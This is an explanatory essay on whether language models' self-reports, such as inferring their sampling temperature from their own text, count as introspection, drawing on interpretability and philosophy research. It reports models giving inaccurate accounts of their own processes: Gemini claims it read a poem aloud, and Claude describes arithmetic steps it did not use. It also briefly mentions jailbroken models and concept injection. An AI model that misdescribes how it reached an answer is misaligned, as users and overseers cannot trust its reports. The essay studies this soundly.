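# Whether a language model reading its own prior outputs counts as introspection

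## How a model's earlier words and internal states reach its later reports

Introspection ordinarily means a person's ability to learn about their own mental states. Large language models, programs that continue a text one small piece at a time, produce sentences that look like the results of introspection, such as descriptions of how they solved a sum or why they picked a word. Researchers disagree about what these self-reports are based on, partly because whatever a model writes becomes part of what it reads next. A model can therefore learn something about itself from its own words, as any other reader could. It may also be able to draw on internal states that were never put into words.

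A small example has room for both. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3, a family of openly downloadable models, the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The version with 14 billion parameters (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts) continued with "an", on its way to "accountant". Suppose a user then asks the model whether it already had the next word in mind when it wrote "an", and the model answers that yes, it did, and the word was "accountant". (The sentence is real. The follow-up question and answer are hypothetical.)

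The answer happens to be true. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that stand for *accountant* at "is", before the model had produced "an" or "accountant", and these features pushed the model towards "an". Switching off features of this kind made the correct "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, turning the features up to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. The internal state therefore influenced the choice of "an", but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model gave that answer because of the state.

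### How a model produces a token

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is everything it can draw on when producing the next token. At the start of the example, the context is just the six words the researchers supplied. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes the whole cycle formally, with numbers from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

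The model first turns each token in the context into a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small) that reflects the token and its position. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, more in larger models). Each layer mixes information from other positions into each list, an operation called attention, and then transforms each list separately. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The *accountant* features are a pattern in the activations at "is".

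Attention runs in one direction only. A position can take in material from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones.

At the last position the model converts the final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2 small), and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose "an" has a probability of 90%, "a" has 8%, and the program draws "an". It appends "an" to the context and repeats the process with seven words instead of six.

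The program stores some of its earlier work to avoid repeating all of it at every step. For each token, at each layer, attention uses two vectors: a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give to this one, and a value, which is the material they receive from it. The stored keys and values make up the KV cache. In GPT-2 small, they come to 18,432 numbers per token (two vectors of 768 numbers at each of 12 layers).

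So when the user asks the question, only the words of the sentence and the internal states the model stored while writing them remain.

### The text route and the internal route

The answer "yes, accountant" could come about in either of these ways:

1. By the text route. The model processes the words "an accountant" in its context. People who write "an" have usually settled on a noun that begins with a vowel sound, and the noun that followed was "accountant", so that was presumably the word in mind. Anyone who knows English could reason the same way.
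2. By the internal route. While processing the question, the model attends to the position of "is", where the stored keys and values still carry a trace of the *accountant* features. That trace drives the answer, and the visible noun doesn't have to.

Both routes are internal in one sense, since a model can only read words by computing activations over them. They differ in how information about the earlier state reaches the later report. The text route carries that information only through the words the model chose.

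The routes come apart if the draw goes the other way. Suppose the unlikely "a" had come up, and the model had carried on grammatically with "a bookkeeper". The activations at "is" would be exactly what they were before, *accountant* features included, because nothing later can reach back and change them. Working from the text, the model would now report that it had "bookkeeper" in mind at "is", which is wrong. Working from the stored states, it could report "accountant", a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The architecture permits this. Whether a given model can do it is a matter for experiment. (A human reader might also guess "accountant" from the phrase about financial records, which is the sort of nuisance that such experiments have to control for.)

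A model could also produce the answer without any connection to its earlier state. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums separately. The accountant answer could have a similar origin. People who write about writing often say that they knew where a sentence was going, and a model trained on their accounts could repeat the claim without consulting its earlier state, and be right by luck.

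The internal route also requires the model to have a relevant internal state to report, and models differ a good deal in how much they plan ahead. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing the second line of a couplet to rhyme with "grab it", represented "rabbit" before it began the line. Suppressing that representation produced a line ending in "habit", and inserting "green" produced a line ending in "green". The evidence for such plans in other models is patchier. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in smaller open models, over 8,640 composed lines, and did not recover one, though its method could have missed a more diffuse plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that signals that could support a plan emerge at the line break as models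 get larger. Two models could therefore write the same couplet and both say "I had the rhyme from the start", even though only one of them did.

### Recomputing the stored states

Now suppose the server deletes the stored states after the model finishes its sentence, and the user asks the question the next morning. The program then has only the transcript. What has the model lost?

Nothing, as it turns out, and the reason is the one-way rule on attention. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activations at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. At the bottom of the stack, $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on the token at $i$ and on its position. Each layer $B_\ell$ then computes

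$$h_i^{(\ell)} = B_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

with no input from positions after $i$. Layer 1 at position $i$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. Layer 2 depends only on layer 1 at those same positions, hence on the same tokens, and so on up the stack. Keys and values are fixed functions of these activations. It follows that the stored state at any position depends on the weights and on the tokens up to that position, and on nothing else. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives the argument in a few lines, and Pakniyat proves it in full.

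With the same weights and the same full context, recomputing from the text brings back the same states. The *accountant* features reappear at "is" the next morning. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six small models by removing the cache and recomputing. With random choice switched off, each model produced the same 30 tokens with or without the cache. Companies that run models rely on this constantly, because two requests that open with the same tokens can share one set of stored states. *SARP* (2026), which concerns keeping those states on disk, cites a measurement of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in which the states for 95.7% of input tokens were already stored.

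Computers round off numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different activations and sometimes a different token. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models with and without stored states at 16-bit precision, and the two texts differed somewhere in every one of 31,500 pairs. At 32-bit precision, the difference between the two sets of probabilities fell to about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ on the paper's measure, and no token changed. Rounding therefore explains the divergence, and the stored states held no information beyond what recomputation provides.

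Commercial services have a further source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, traces most of this variation to server load, which changes how many requests a machine processes together and therefore the order of the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes the variation while still reusing stored states, but with an average slowdown of about 34%.

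### When the text does not bring the states back

The result requires the full context. Deleting "Someone who handles financial records" from before "is an accountant" leaves the remaining tokens the same but changes their states, because the old state at "is" depended on the deleted words. Engineers face this problem when they want to reuse a passage's stored states after different text. The system in *KVBoost* (2026) gives each passage two labels, one computed from its own tokens and one that also covers everything before them. If the fuller label matches, the system can reuse the stored states exactly. If only the passage's own tokens match, it has to recompute part of the stored material. *Request Order Matters* (2026) describes one such system, which measures the squared distance between each token's stored key and the key computed in the current context, then recomputes the tokens with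 the largest gaps.

The same thing happens in long conversations, because a program that runs out of room drops the oldest text. If the program then recomputes the later states from the remaining text, they lose any influence from the missing text. If it keeps the old vectors for the later tokens, nobody could rebuild the model's states from the remaining words.

Changing the activations directly has a similar effect. In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector for an unrelated concept while the model processes "is", without changing any of the words. The stored states then differ from any that rereading the transcript would produce. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test whether a model's later answers depend on the stored states.

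The weights must also be the same for a stored state to be reused. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says that the model, the way it splits text into tokens, the positions and the preceding tokens must all match. A different model reading the same words computes different states, as the accountant example shows. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the smallest Qwen-3 models always produced "a" and seldom had any planning features active. If one of them were given the larger model's transcript, it would read "an accountant" without the internal plan that had led to "an".

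### What the random draw leaves behind

Each token is sampled after the last layer has finished, and only the selected token goes back into the model. In Pakniyat's notation, the stored state evolves as $X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w)$, so the next state depends only on the current state and the new token $w$. Temperature is also applied after the last layer, so it affects later states only through the tokens it helped to select. A model that reports its own temperature correctly must therefore have inferred it from its text.

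Engineers call text that someone else puts in the model's turn a prefill. If the user had typed "a" after "is", the stored states from then on would be identical to those that follow when the model draws "a" by chance. The model might still detect that "a" was a surprising word there, because the stored state at "is" keeps much of what went into its scores for the next word. But it could not detect whether chance or a person put the word there.

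A sceptic about model introspection can argue that the stored states contain nothing private, since anyone with the transcript and a copy of the weights could recompute them all. A defender can reply that recomputing a model's states is very different from reading its words, and that the user in the example, who sees "an accountant" on a screen, has only read the words. Both are right about the mechanism, but they disagree about what makes knowledge one's own.

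### Immediacy, privileged access and self-observation

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) summarises many traditional accounts of introspection as treating it as immediate and privileged. On these accounts, it is immediate because nothing outside the mind stands between a person and their own mental state, whereas sight depends on the external world and the sense of where one's limbs are depends on the body. It is privileged because it gives people a better way of knowing their own states than any comparable way open to others, who have to rely on the external world and can make mistakes there. Many authors doubt this picture. On rival accounts, people understand their own minds by applying to their own behaviour much the same abilities they use to understand everyone else.

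Self-observation is learning about oneself from evidence that another observer could use in the same way, as when someone notices their hands shaking and concludes that they are nervous. The text route looks much like self-observation, because the user can see "an accountant" just as well as the model can. The internal route looks closer to the traditional picture of introspection, although it also involves several processing steps, which a copy of the model could run too. Published definitions disagree on whether a model is introspecting or only observing itself when it learns about an earlier state by reading words that the state helped to produce. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* rules out any self-report whose link to the state passes through the model's own output, while Comșa and Shanahan require only that the report be accurate and that the state have helped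 to cause it.

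## Why inferring a setting from one's own text might count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose what they call a lightweight conception of introspection, which today's language models could satisfy. Under it, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. By "internal" they broadly mean hidden from the user, though they concede that the line is blurry even for people.

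The definition doesn't limit what the causal process may run through, so it can include words the model has already written. The model that planned "accountant" and wrote "an accountant" later said that it had had the word in mind. If it inferred this by reading its own sentence, its answer still counts as introspection on the lightweight account, because the answer is true and the plan helped cause the sentence, which helped cause the answer. The same true answer doesn't count if the model was only repeating what human writers tend to say.

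### Definitions without immediacy

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, had already proposed a broader definition, under which a system introspects when it forms representations of its current mental states and can use that information to control what it is doing. Someone who notices a strong temptation to start an argument, and so leaves the room, has used introspection in this sense. The system only has to be able to use the information this way, and it doesn't have to recognise the states as mental.

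Comșa and Shanahan present their account as being in line with Kammerer and Frankish's 2023 definition, but they require an accurate report. Kammerer and Frankish require neither accuracy nor a report, and allow for minds that badly misdescribe their own states and even benefit from doing so. Comșa and Shanahan also replace "mental states" with "internal states", because people associate mental states with consciousness. This change allows them to include their main example, the sampling temperature, which is a number that someone passes to the program that picks the tokens. It is hard to see a temperature as a belief, a desire or anything similar, so it may not be a suitable target for introspection under the 2023 definition.

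Neither definition requires introspection to be immediate. Comșa and Shanahan leave this requirement out because philosophers dispute whether even human introspection is immediate, and a definition for machines that included it would be open to the same dispute. They take no side on the human case, and they allow that models might have more direct ways of knowing themselves.

Kammerer and Frankish want to compare possible forms of introspection in animals, machines and aliens, and they worry that a requirement based on how self-knowledge seems to humans might reflect a human peculiarity or mistake. So they treat directness as a matter of degree. A mercury thermometer, for example, represents temperature much more directly than a few pixels in a phone's weather app do. They also imagine people who cannot detect their own emotions, but whose brains monitor their raised voices, rapid gestures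 and the frightened reactions of others, and then make them literally see red. These people would learn that they were angry entirely from evidence that a bystander could also see, and Kammerer and Frankish would still call this a form of introspection.

They expect some readers to object that this isn't what "introspection" means. They answer that such readers can use another word, such as "introspection*", and the research can go on as before. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it gives no reason to think that reading one's own text is introspection in the ordinary sense.

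### A poem and its invented history

Comșa and Shanahan tested their definition on Google's Gemini models in late 2024. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, at its default temperature of 1.0, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and then listed six steps: brainstorming, imagery, sound, theme, structure and rhyme, and revision. Under revision, it wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times and made small adjustments until it felt right.

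Gemini cannot read a poem aloud before sending it. Its talk of revision might make sense for a model that works through drafts before answering, but Gemini didn't do that. Other steps it described can be read more charitably. For instance, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could correspond to activations that represent features of elephants. Comșa and Shanahan still don't count the report as introspection, because they find it far more plausible that Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work, in which case its account has no causal link to the process that produced the poem.

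This is a judgement about plausibility, since they didn't examine Gemini's activations, and it is riskier than it looks. Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have sounded like a human conceit too, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of it in the model's internals in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Planning or Improvisation?* points out that they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, so "I picked the rhyme first" could be true of one poem and false of another by the same model.

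A true report might still not depend on the internal state it describes. The post *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes cases in which researchers change a model's internal state and the model reports the change accurately, but the report doesn't depend on that state. Training could also produce a true but independent report by teaching a model to plan its rhymes and, separately, to say that it plans them.

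Comșa and Shanahan print two more poems with reports. In one report, Gemini again says it started with the key characteristics of elephants and read the poem aloud several times, which looks like a stock answer. But all three poems open with nearly the same two lines, so the reports may be similar just because the poems are. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change how the model composes and see whether its account changes too.

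### Asking a model for its temperature

The second case study uses temperature because people have nothing like it, so there are no human reports of sampling temperature for a model to imitate. The user also sets the value for each request, so the model cannot have learned it in training. Comșa and Shanahan used an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose output varied more across the range from 0 to 2, and treated 0.5 as low and 1.5 as high.

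The researchers needed three attempts to find a prompt that worked. When they asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then told Gemini that it was a language model with such a parameter, and asked whether the value was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini described its responses as consistent and focused, and answered "relatively low". At 1.5, it rambled about "shadow parameters" and never gave an estimate.

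The third prompt gave the model some evidence. Gemini had to write a short sentence about elephants, then a short paragraph on whether that sentence suggested a high or low temperature, and finally a single word, HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote: "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents." It cited the unconventional imagery and answered HIGH.

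Comșa and Shanahan count these two answers as introspection because the temperature shaped the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to a correct report of the temperature.

High temperatures also produced failures. Of the ten further high-temperature responses in the paper, two end in LOW. In one, Gemini claimed that all montane African elephants prefer the "grassland ecobiome", and took the sentence's shortness and simplicity as a sign of a low setting. Several others collapse into unrelated words before ending in HIGH. Some correct answers come with reasons that would better support LOW. After a sentence about elephants ambling with "remarkable showmanship", Gemini cited the sentence's "somewhat unambiguous verbiage" and answered HIGH.

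The two errors in ten responses can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the authors chose which responses to show. They say that their goals were "conceptual rather than empirical" and leave measurement to others. The examples illustrate what a self-report inferred from the model's own text would look like, but they don't establish that Gemini could produce one reliably. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and more varied prompts, and found that accuracy was no better than chance.

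### How much a sentence reveals about its temperature

The text contains evidence about the temperature setting, $T$. The program divides each token's score by $T$, takes the exponentials of the results, and divides each exponential by their sum to get the probabilities. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 0.5$, their probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $T = 1.5$, the probabilities are closer together, at about 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148.

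| Score of token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1.5 | What drawing it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | low, by about 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 | high, by about 2.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | high, by about 9 to 1 |

The last column compares the two probabilities in each row. The least likely token turns up about nine times as often at the high setting as at the low one. A reader who considered the two settings equally likely should be about 90% confident that the setting is high after seeing that token.

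A single token can mislead, and it takes slightly more than five draws of the top token to cancel one draw of the bottom token. But if a sentence consisted of ten such choices, the odds would typically reach about 30 to 1 in favour of "high" when the setting was 1.5, and about 10 to 1 in favour of "low" when it was 0.5. Real sentences are less informative because many of their tokens are close to certain at either setting.

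Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a measuring method. A program runs a finished text through a model to get the scores at every step, then looks for the temperature that makes the observed tokens most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives a simple condition for the estimate $\hat{T}$:

$$\sum_n z_{\text{obs}}^{(n)} = \sum_n \mathbb{E}\big[z^{(n)} \mid \hat{T}\big]$$

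Here $z_{\text{obs}}^{(n)}$ is the score of the token that appeared at step $n$, and the right-hand side adds up the average scores expected at temperature $\hat{T}$. In the three-token example, the expected score is about 1.85 at $T = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $T = 1.5$. A long text whose token scores average about 1.41 therefore points to the high setting.

Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on texts of 200 tokens from a range of small and medium-sized models. When the same model wrote the text and supplied the scores, the estimated temperature was usually close to the true one, except at the extremes. Very low temperatures all produce the same text, so they can't be distinguished from it, and the errors at very high temperatures remain unexplained. When a different model supplied the scores, the estimates ranged from nearly as good to useless.

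An outside program does all of this arithmetic with the exact scores. Gemini's written reasoning used a much cruder rule, that plain sentences suggest a low temperature and strange ones a high temperature. The rule has some basis, but subject matter makes it less reliable. Mikhaylovskiy also ran the method on text written by people, who have no temperature setting, and got average temperature estimates of 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. If the kind of text shifts even the full calculation, it could easily mislead a reader who judges by how whimsical a sentence sounds.

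### Why the evidence has to come from the tokens

The temperature is part of the process that produces a model's words, but it acts only after the model has computed its scores, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) both describe. It can therefore affect a later report only through the tokens that the program draws. If two runs of the elephant prompt, at 0.5 and 1.5, happened to produce the same sentence about the largest land animals, the model's internal state would be the same in both runs until the next draw.

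Comșa and Shanahan agree that the model has no direct access to the temperature setting, and that the setting is connected to the model's report through its growing context. Temperature is therefore an unusually clean test of their definition, because a correct answer has to come by the text route, whereas in the accountant example it could also have come by the internal route. Anyone who calls a correct and well-founded report of temperature introspective has to accept that the text route can be enough.

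### One response, and a hidden monologue

Comșa and Shanahan raise an objection to their own method. At each turn of a conversation, a model receives the transcript so far and continues it. Someone could give one model's transcript to another model, which would continue it as if it had written the earlier turns. A report about an earlier turn might then come from a different entity than the one it describes.

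They respond that Gemini writes the sentence, reflects on it and gives its verdict in one unbroken reply, which they treat as "a unitary operation" of a single entity, the conversational agent. They add that human memory is also prone to error and changes under social influence.

The boundary between turns matters less than this suggests, since the same weights applied to the same full transcript produce the same states either way. But the restriction is useful in practice because the user sets the temperature once per request, so a single value governs both the sentence and the verdict. Between turns, the user could change the temperature or switch models, and the old sentence would then be evidence about a setting that no longer applied.

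Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, raises a more basic objection. Introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts through it, with memories and beliefs that give rise to later ones in the right way. Zakharova considers the chat history that a model rereads at each step only an external record. Some philosophers would reply that a subject could exist for just a moment and still introspect. Zakharova answers them with a second argument: a person who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else, but when a model judges its temperature setting from a sentence, it is always an open question whose sentence it is.

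Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and a user prefills the model's turn with the line about relentless hordes. A model that goes by the text will answer HIGH. The lightweight account sensibly says this is not introspection, because the report is false and the actual setting played no part in producing the sentence. But the model could reason exactly as it does in the successful case and have no way of noticing the difference, so whether it had introspected would depend on whether the model or the user wrote the sentence.

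Comșa and Shanahan also point out that the reasoning need not be visible. OpenAI's o-series, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all write out reasoning before they answer, and a service can hide it from the user. If the elephant sentence and the reflection were both in this hidden text, the user would see only the word HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan liken the hidden text to human inner monologue. They suggest that a model could gauge its uncertainty the same way, by generating several answers to a question and checking how similar they were, perhaps with a short program. It would then report high confidence if the answers agreed.

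Hiding the text makes the process internal in their sense, but it doesn't change how the model gets its information, because hidden tokens are randomly sampled and added to the context in the same way as visible ones. Song and colleagues reply that it also adds nothing of practical value, since someone else could prompt the model, collect some text and assess it.

### What the definition excludes

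The lightweight account rules out inaccurate reports, such as the two LOW answers at high temperature, and mimicry, which lacks the causal link. Comșa and Shanahan apply the causal test to the poem report as a whole, but it gives different results for different sentences. Gemini said that it chose an AABB rhyme scheme. Comșa and Shanahan allow, on a charitable reading, that the rhyme in the first two lines helped to cause the same pattern in the later ones. Gemini could then have identified the pattern from the finished poem. The process would have shaped the text on which Gemini based its report, as with temperature, so this claim should pass even though the claim about reading aloud fails.

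A causal link can also exist without the model learning anything. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* says that the definition needs to spell out the causal process, because deviant ones are easy to imagine. For example, suppose a model ignores its sentence and always scores LOW two points above HIGH. At $T = 0.5$, it will say HIGH about 2% of the time. At $T = 1.5$, the flatter probabilities raise this to about 21%. Some of those HIGH answers will be correct, and the high temperature will have helped to cause them. Read literally, the definition counts these correct answers as introspective, even though the model ignored what it had written.

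A stricter wording helps only a little. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that changing the property would change the report. This excludes a stock answer that would have been the same regardless, but it doesn't clearly exclude the model with the fixed preference, because raising the temperature changes how often that model says HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan ask for a "relevant" causal connection, and their example suggests that a connection is relevant when the sentence carries evidence about the temperature and the model uses it as evidence. Under that condition, the model that reads its sentence still qualifies and the one with the fixed preference doesn't. But the condition concerns how the model arrives at its answer, which a causal link alone doesn't specify.

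Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who works out their own mental states from behavioural data or brain scans is not introspecting, because with current technology the results wouldn't usually be available for controlling behaviour in the moment. They explicitly count inference from one's own past behaviour as introspection, so Zakharova reads too much into the scientist case when concluding from it that such inference shouldn't count. Unlike the scientist, a model can judge a sentence it has just written and adjust the next one straight away.

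Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, argues that their definition doesn't exclude the scientist. Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself, and presumably acted on what he observed. Someone could likewise study their own unconscious mental states and act on the results. This would be unusual, but the definition would still cover it. Stoljar would instead limit introspection to conscious mental states, and to a "distinctive" process, one that differs from the perception and inference people use to understand others. This would exclude the scientist, Gemini's verdict on its elephant sentence, and the people who see red when they are angry. Stoljar accepts that this definition makes it a substantive question whether humans can introspect at all, and notes that some philosophers, including Gilbert Ryle, have denied that they can.

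## The requirement that self-knowledge not pass through the model's output

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four criteria that a model's description of its own internal state must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness. One criterion would exclude Gemini's verdict on its elephant sentence because Gemini reached it by reading what it had written, a more specific reason than Stoljar's.

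### The four criteria

*Accuracy* requires that a model's description of itself be true, and *grounding* requires that a different state would have led to a different description. These conditions come close to what Comșa and Shanahan already require. If a model calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because training taught it to, its description is accurate but not grounded.

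*Internality* requires that the state's influence on the description not pass through words the model has already produced. Comșa and Shanahan leave this condition out. Lindsey gives two examples of what it excludes. In one, a user has jailbroken a model, or got it to drop its safety training, and the model infers this from how unusual its last few replies are. In the other, a researcher has added a vector that makes a model keep returning to one subject, and the model recognises this after writing a few sentences.

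Both models are right, and in both cases the altered state caused the text that revealed it, so the lightweight account would count both conclusions as introspection. Lindsey calls this ability "pseudo-introspective", useful in practice but lacking the private quality that people usually associate with introspection. This distinction appeals to the traditional picture, which Comșa and Shanahan deliberately left out of their definition, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares their doubts.

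The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, excludes a case that satisfies internality. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that push a model to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The sentence is true and the influence did not go through earlier text, but the model had not represented anything about its own state before it produced the word. Lindsey therefore requires that the model first represent the fact that it is having a thought about love, and that its description come from that representation.

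Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't show such representations directly. Instead, they ask the model a question whose answer the urge alone can't produce. A push towards "love" doesn't produce a "yes" when the model is asked whether it notices any unexpected thoughts.

### Two readings of internality

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes two conditions in its internality requirement. The first is that the influence of the state "should not route through the model's sampled outputs". The second is that the description can't be something a person could infer from the model's earlier outputs; if it is, the response doesn't demonstrate introspective awareness. The jailbroken model and the obsessed model fail both conditions, so it is easy to miss that the conditions are different.

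A self-report can avoid passing through the model's output and still fail a test that excludes anything a reader could infer from that output. In a hypothetical case, a researcher injects the concept *ocean* throughout a conversation about gardening, and the model writes three paragraphs about tides and waves. When the user asks what is on its mind, the model says "the ocean". The researcher then replaces those paragraphs with three that never mention water, leaves the injection on, and gets the same answer. With the original paragraphs and no injection, the model says "gardening". So the injected state, not the text, produced the answer "the ocean", but anyone who had read the original paragraphs could have given the same answer.

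For the opposite case, suppose training has led a model to open its replies with "Certainly" when its confidence in the answer is low and "Of course" when it is high. After a reply that opens with "Certainly", a user asks how confident the model was. The model relies only on that opening word and correctly reports low confidence. Changing the word would have changed the report, so the model's confidence influenced the report entirely through the output. Yet a reader of the conversation couldn't have inferred low confidence from "Certainly", and would more likely have guessed that confidence was high.

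A researcher with a few thousand of the model's transcripts might work out the habit. Whether a description "can be inferred" from the text therefore depends on who is inferring and what they know, which Lindsey doesn't specify. Song and colleagues centre their own definition on a comparison with outsiders. The route condition also has a gap. In the accountant example, both the visible noun and the stored *accountant* features could be available to the model, and either might have been enough, so it is unclear whether the influence "routed through" the text. The inference condition clearly excludes the answer, because the noun is in the text.

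Lindsey notes in a footnote that the criteria specify when a *response demonstrates* introspective awareness, and that a model could in principle introspect without showing it in its responses. People who can't speak or write presumably introspect too. The inference condition makes sense as a rule of evidence. A student who gives the right answer with the answer sheet on the desk may well have known it, but the answer doesn't prove that. Likewise, a model that fails the inference condition may have introspected. The route condition looks more like a claim about what introspection is. Anyone who accepts it must conclude that a model whose report came only through its text did not introspect.

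### Turning the requirement into a scoring rule

An experimenter can avoid choosing between the two conditions by testing the model before it has written anything revealing. At that point there is no text that the influence could pass through or that a reader could draw on. The injected-thought experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* works this way.

Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", this meant recording the activations just before a model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the words "Trial 1" and continued throughout the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply succeeded if it was coherent,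 claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim *before* mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. None of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials without an injection, though this is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When the injection was too weak, the model usually detected nothing. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. For example, with "vegetables" injected, the model replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Intermediate strengths produced replies such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

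The order rule matters most for a reply that Opus 4.1 gave when the injection came at a later layer. The model denied detecting anything, then said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Under the rule, this is a failure, because the model noticed only after it had written the word, which any reader would have found odd there.

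The failure doesn't prove that the model used only the text. It might have compared "amphitheaters" with stored states from before the word. A separate experiment in the same paper, which forces a word into the model's reply, suggests that some models can make this kind of comparison. The order rule excludes such cases so that we can be more certain about the ones it accepts.

Requiring a model to claim detection before it mentions the concept also protects only the claim of detection. The model can still infer the concept from hints it writes afterwards. With "poetry" injected, Opus 4.1 wrote that something seemed to be arriving from outside, compared it to a whisper, suggested that it was about language itself, and only then named poetry. It may have drawn the word "poetry" from those hints, which came after the claim of detection and so could not have influenced that claim.

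### Saying yes for the wrong reason

A model can also meet the internality requirement by accident. If an injected vector makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, the influence is internal and no earlier text reveals it, but the model has detected nothing. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

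The results depend heavily on the prompt, though. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Smaller and openly available models have done worse on these controls. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that injection also pushed open models towards "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same problem in small models and suggests that it may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also treats the yes-or-no test as confounded, because the intervention itself shifts models towards "yes". *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on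 a very large open model.

### Newer measurements

Anthropic has released several generations of models since Opus 4.1, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the 20% figure shouldn't be carried over to them. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a more recent result, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers injected a concept only while Sonnet 4.5 was processing the user's message. They then prefilled the start of its reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, and the model had to say what the thought was. It named the injected concept in most trials, whereas its most likely answer without an injection was "elephant". The prefilled words gave no clue to the concept, and the injection didn't make the model say the concept word any earlier in its reply. The information must therefore have travelled from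 the user's message through stored states, which satisfies internality on either reading. But because the researchers had already written the claim of detection, the result is evidence about whether the model can name an injected concept, not about how often it would have noticed the injection unaided.

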